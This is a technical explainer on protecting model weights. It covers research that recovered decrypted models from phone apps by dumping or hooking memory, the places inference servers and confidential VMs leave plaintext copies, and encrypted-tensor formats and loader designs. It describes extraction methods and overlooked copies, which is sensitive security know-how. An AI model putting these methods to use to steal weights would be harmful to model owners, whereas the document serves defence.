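An inference server with a properly encrypted disk and no swap can still hold several plaintext copies of its model. The software that loads the model makes some copies to start faster and others to fit the model to the hardware, and it often doesn't delete them. Whether anyone can steal these copies depends on who can inspect the machine. On a phone, the owner may be able to, and researchers have recovered decrypted models from many commercial phone apps.

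### Models recovered from phone apps

Many phone apps contain small neural networks that recognise faces or read ID cards without sending anything to a server. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined how well developers protected these models. They collected 46,753 Android apps from three stores, choosing new and trending apps from all 55 categories of Google Play and recently updated apps from two Chinese stores.

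Of these apps, 1,468 contained models. The researchers counted a model as protected only if its file looked encrypted, meaning its bytes were almost perfectly random. By this test, 602 apps (41%) left their models unprotected, so anyone could unpack the app and copy them. On Google Play, only 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 59% and 66% in the Chinese stores.

That left 866 apps with encrypted models. An app has to decrypt its model to use it, so the researchers ran apps on their own phones and watched the memory with Frida, a tool that inserts code into running programs. They mainly copied large blocks of memory just before an app released them. If that failed, they copied the app's whole heap or intercepted the functions that load and decrypt models.

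They tried 82 apps and got the model to run in 29. Some of the others were banking and loan apps that required a local bank account. The researchers recovered models from 18 of the 29, or 62%, although the paper gives 66% and later papers repeat that figure. They had picked many of the apps for their popular models, so the percentage may not hold for all 866. Developers often license the same model from a specialist company, so the 18 successes affected 347 apps.

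The main method worked for 12 of the 15 recovered models that the paper details, because their apps released the memory without erasing it. Erasing the model first would have defeated this method, but not the interception of the decryption function. One lending app encrypted each model, packed the models into an archive and encrypted the archive too, but the researchers still found the plaintext in memory.

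Some vendors' software checked a licence before decrypting a model. App developers shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app, so a thief could copy the licence without searching through memory. Others leave keys in container images in much the same way.

### Later studies, up to 2026

Newer tools have automated more of the work. DeMistify, for example, finds the parts of an app that run its model and generates scripts to call them, so the thief doesn't need to understand the app. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeMistify could reuse the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 apps.

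Copying models out of memory is still hard to do in bulk. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, point out that the attacker has to know the model's format and may have to register an account before an app loads the model. They consider even traditional encryption highly effective against large-scale theft. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, also list custom encryption and unusual software as serious obstacles. Encryption therefore protects better against the theft of every model in an app store than against the theft of one particular model.

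Plaintext models are still common. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined the models built into Apple's operating systems and found readable parameters in 368 of 1,137 files and bundles. The count includes duplicates from different Apple platforms and 43 weight files that may not contain real weights, because the researchers' samples from them contained only one repeated value. Those 43 files make up about half of the exposed data by size. Apple may see little reason to hide such models, which do jobs like sorting text messages.

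### How a confidential VM differs from a phone

A phone's owner can unlock the operating system and attach Frida, a tool for inspecting running programs, to any app. Once the app decrypts its model, the plaintext is in memory that the owner controls, and the owner can run software to read it without anyone else's approval. An owner who steals the model this way doesn't have to send it over a network, because it is already on the phone.

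The host of a confidential VM owns the machine, but it can't attach a tool like Frida to the guest's programs from outside or add one to the approved image without failing attestation. Sun and colleagues' method would work only for someone who already had privileged access inside the guest, such as an intruder or a developer with an SSH login, or for a host that had started the VM in the processor's debug mode.

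Some researchers want to give phones similar protection. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way to run a language model inside TrustZone, the isolated area of Arm processors, because owners can break the phone's normal restrictions. *FlexServe* (2026) has a related aim and warns that an attacker who compromises the phone's kernel can steal the weights during inference. The GPU was an early obstacle because TrustZone couldn't easily reach it, and Sun and colleagues found that 54% of the apps with models used it.

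Models on inference servers can also be much larger than those in mobile apps. The largest model in Sun and colleagues' detailed list was 20 MB. A 140 GB model is 7,000 times larger, so a thief would find it much harder to copy out of a server unnoticed. But the server's software may leave whole copies in ordinary files, where an intruder doesn't have to search memory for them.

### Where an inference server puts plaintext weights

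Many language models come as safetensors files, a format from Hugging Face, which hosts models on its website. Each file begins with a header that lists the model's tensors (the arrays that hold its weights) and their positions. The weights follow as raw numbers. vLLM and other inference servers can read this format directly.

An ordinary safetensors file isn't encrypted. If the owner encrypts the whole file, including the header, the server can't read it. The simplest solution is to have another program decrypt the files first and give the server a normal model directory. The server then needs no changes, but the guest has a complete plaintext copy of the weights before the server starts.

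Other copies can follow:

| Copy | How it arises | When it disappears by default |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypted download | A program decrypts the model files to a disk | When somebody deletes the files |
| Hugging Face cache | The download library keeps the files it fetches | When somebody deletes them |
| tmpfs or shared memory | A program decrypts the files into a directory held in memory | When somebody deletes the files or the guest shuts down |
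| Memory-mapped pages | The kernel keeps recently read parts of a file in memory | When the kernel needs the space, or when somebody deletes the file and no program is using it |
| Converted or quantized model | A tool changes the format or stores each weight in fewer bits | With the process if it is only in memory, otherwise on deletion |
| Compiled engine | A tool such as TensorRT prepares the model for one type of GPU | When somebody deletes the engine file |
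| Offloaded weights | The server keeps part of the model in main memory to save GPU memory | When the server exits |
| Checkpoint | Training or export software saves the model | When somebody deletes it |

When the server exits, Linux takes back the process's own memory but doesn't delete the files, so any file in tmpfs stays in memory. The kernel can also move such a file to swap if the guest has any.

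The Hugging Face cache is normally in a hidden directory in the user's home folder. It keeps files so that the next start doesn't need another download. The cache contains only ciphertext if the owner uploaded an encrypted model, but plaintext if the owner relied on a private repository and an access token instead. Deleting the plaintext copy is easy to get wrong because the model directory in the cache usually contains links to files stored elsewhere. A script that removes `model.safetensors` from that directory may remove only the link and leave the weights in place.

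Memory mapping lets a server treat a file as if it were already in memory, and the kernel reads each page when the server first uses it. If the file is on an encrypted disk, the decrypted pages form another copy in the guest's memory. Mapping a file in tmpfs doesn't add a copy, since its pages are already in memory.

Quantization makes a stolen copy easier to move. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks a 140 GB model to about 35 GB, usually with only a small loss of quality. Some servers quantize a model while loading it and keep the result in memory. Separate tools write the quantized weights to a new directory, which the owner may forget to delete along with the original.

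TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's inference software, can run a model from a compiled engine. The engine file contains the weights by default, though TensorRT can also build engines without them. Compiling doesn't protect the model, because a thief with the same type of GPU and compatible software can run the engine. Researchers can also turn other kinds of compiled models back into editable ones. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a tool called REDLC that did this for 18 common models with 99% accuracy, and *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents another decompiler. TensorRT-LLM's newer PyTorch-based mode loads ordinary model files instead of an engine.

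An owner can avoid several of these copies by converting, quantizing and compiling the model before encrypting it. The production guest then decrypts only the version it will run. However, a compiled engine works only with certain GPUs and software versions, so the owner may have to prepare several.

Offloading is the one case in the table where the server needs the extra copy for as long as it runs. vLLM can keep some weights in main memory and send them to the GPU for each token it generates. This is slow in confidential mode. If the encrypted link carries 4 GB per second, as on the first H100 systems, 20 GB of offloaded weights add about five seconds per token. vLLM also has a sleep mode that frees the GPU for other work. Its lighter setting moves the weights to main memory, where an ordinary core dump could include them, while the deeper setting discards them.

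Checkpoints are mainly a risk when a guest also trains the model. Training software saves the weights regularly so that a crash doesn't lose days of work, and each save can be a complete model. A guest that only answers requests may also write checkpoints, because vLLM can save each GPU's share of the model as a separate file to speed up later startups.

An owner can look for forgotten copies by stopping a test server and searching the guest's disks and tmpfs directories for samples of the weights, just as they would scan a dump. Quantized and compiled versions may contain different bytes, so the owner needs samples from those too.

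### Loading 140 GB through tmpfs or in pieces

Suppose the 140 GB model consists of 28 files, or shards, of 5 GB each, and the guest's GPUs have enough memory for all of it. The amount of main memory needed depends on how the guest decrypts the model:

| Method | Encrypted data in main memory | Plaintext in main memory | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download everything to tmpfs, decrypt it there, then read it into the server's own buffer | 140 GB | 280 GB | 420 GB |
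| Decrypt to tmpfs during the download, then read it into the server's own buffer | Very little | 280 GB | 280 GB |
| Decrypt to tmpfs during the download, then map the files | Very little | 140 GB | 140 GB |
| Decrypt one shard at a time, with an extra copy for Python | 5 GB | 10 GB | 15 GB |
| Decrypt one shard at a time in the same buffer | 5 GB at first | 5 GB afterwards | 5 GB |

These figures leave out the operating system, the server's other data and the encrypted staging buffer for the GPU. They are also based on a loader that reuses its buffers and waits for each shard to reach the GPU before starting the next. Preparing the next shard during the transfer would make loading faster but roughly double the last two totals.

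tmpfs also has a size limit, which Linux sets to half of the machine's RAM by default. A guest with 256 GB could therefore store only 128 GB in tmpfs, and the model wouldn't fit unless somebody raised the limit.

Decrypting in pieces also reduces the time that plaintext spends in main memory. If each shard takes six seconds, loading the model takes 168 seconds, but each shard needs to stay in main memory for little more than six seconds. With the tmpfs method, the whole model may stay there for months.

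An owner who uses tmpfs can delete the files once the model is on the GPU, but this frees the memory only after every program has closed and unmapped them. If a server keeps a file mapped, the plaintext remains even though the file no longer appears in any directory.

### Encrypting each tensor separately

The encryption format has to support decryption in pieces. AES-GCM, a common way of encrypting data and detecting changes to it, can handle at most about 64 GiB in one message, so a 140 GB model needs at least three messages. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights are large enough to exceed such limits. Smaller messages also let the loader verify each piece before using it. If a whole file is one message, the loader can't verify any of the data until it has processed the last byte.

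*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the safetensors format by encrypting each tensor with its own random key and encrypting those keys with a master key. The header stays readable, so a server can still find and load individual tensors. A digital signature protects the header against changes, and the loader can get the master key from a broker after attestation. The format works with vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers library without changes to either.

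In principle, a guest using this format needs no plaintext model file, but the researchers' test version used far more memory than the example above implies. Loading a tensor of about 300 MiB took nearly 900 MiB at its peak, because the library held the encrypted data, the decrypted data and another copy for Python. The ratio was the same for an entire model with 32 billion parameters, which needed about 65 GB without encryption and 195 GB with it. At that ratio, a 140 GB model would need about 420 GB, as much as the most wasteful tmpfs method.

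The library also keeps decrypted tensors in memory to avoid decrypting them again. This could make sense for a program that runs the model on the CPU, but a server that has copied the weights to a GPU gains little from it. Zhu and colleagues designed the format to protect the model file from someone without the keys, not to protect the loader's memory.

Decryption took only 0.06 of the 0.41 seconds needed to load the 300 MiB tensor. Copying data and converting it for Python took almost all the rest. At these speeds, a 140 GB model would take about three minutes to load, and decryption would account for only 25 seconds of that. A loader that avoided the extra copies would therefore be faster and leave less plaintext behind.

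The format has two other weaknesses:

- The readable header reveals the names and sizes of all the tensors, and therefore much of the model's architecture. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count the architecture among the things an owner may want to keep secret.
- The library decrypts a tensor only when a program first asks for it. This saves memory if the program doesn't need the whole model, but the loader has to keep the master key, or be able to request it again, until it has loaded the last tensor. A server that wants to erase the key early should load everything at startup.

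### Where published designs decrypt the model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an arrangement that would keep plaintext weights out of main memory. The GPU or other AI chip proves its identity to the key service and receives the weight key itself. The guest passes on encrypted weights that it can't decrypt, and they become plaintext only in the chip's memory. The CPU then doesn't need a TEE to protect the model.

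Their other arrangement resembles NVIDIA's reference architecture, in which the guest decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU. In both designs, the loader determines whether the plaintext is a 140 GB file or a small buffer. An owner reviewing such a system should therefore check what the loader writes, as well as whether decryption takes place inside the TEE.

Guides for confidential containers give the loader's job to different programs:

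- Alibaba Cloud's guide for vLLM uses a sidecar. After attestation, the sidecar receives the key, decrypts the model files and mounts them in the inference server's container.
- An experimental project, Red Hat's *Confidential Inferencing*, uses a helper container that runs before the server and copies the model into a ramdisk, a file system in the guest's memory. This puts the whole model in main memory, as with tmpfs.
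- In another Red Hat example, the application requests the key and decrypts the model file itself. A team can therefore choose to decrypt in pieces, but has to write or adapt the code.

Alibaba Cloud's approach is convenient because the inference server reads normal files. The platform adds the sidecar automatically, so the owner doesn't have to change the application or its image. But any program that can read the mounted directory can copy the model without obtaining the key. A sidecar could decrypt each part of the model only when the server reads it, which would avoid storing a second full file, but the kernel might still keep the decrypted pages in memory. The owner should give only the inference server access to the directory and remove the directory once the model has loaded.

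Removing the plaintext makes restarts harder. If the server process crashes while the guest keeps running, a plaintext copy in tmpfs lets the server restart without a download or a key. Without that copy, the guest has to contact the broker and decrypt the model again.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of particularly risky models keep the key service offline and connect it only when a server needs to decrypt weights. An attacker who broke into the guest while the service was offline couldn't request the key. But if the server crashed at night, it would stay down until somebody reconnected the key service, so the team running it would have a strong reason to keep a plaintext copy of the weights in tmpfs.
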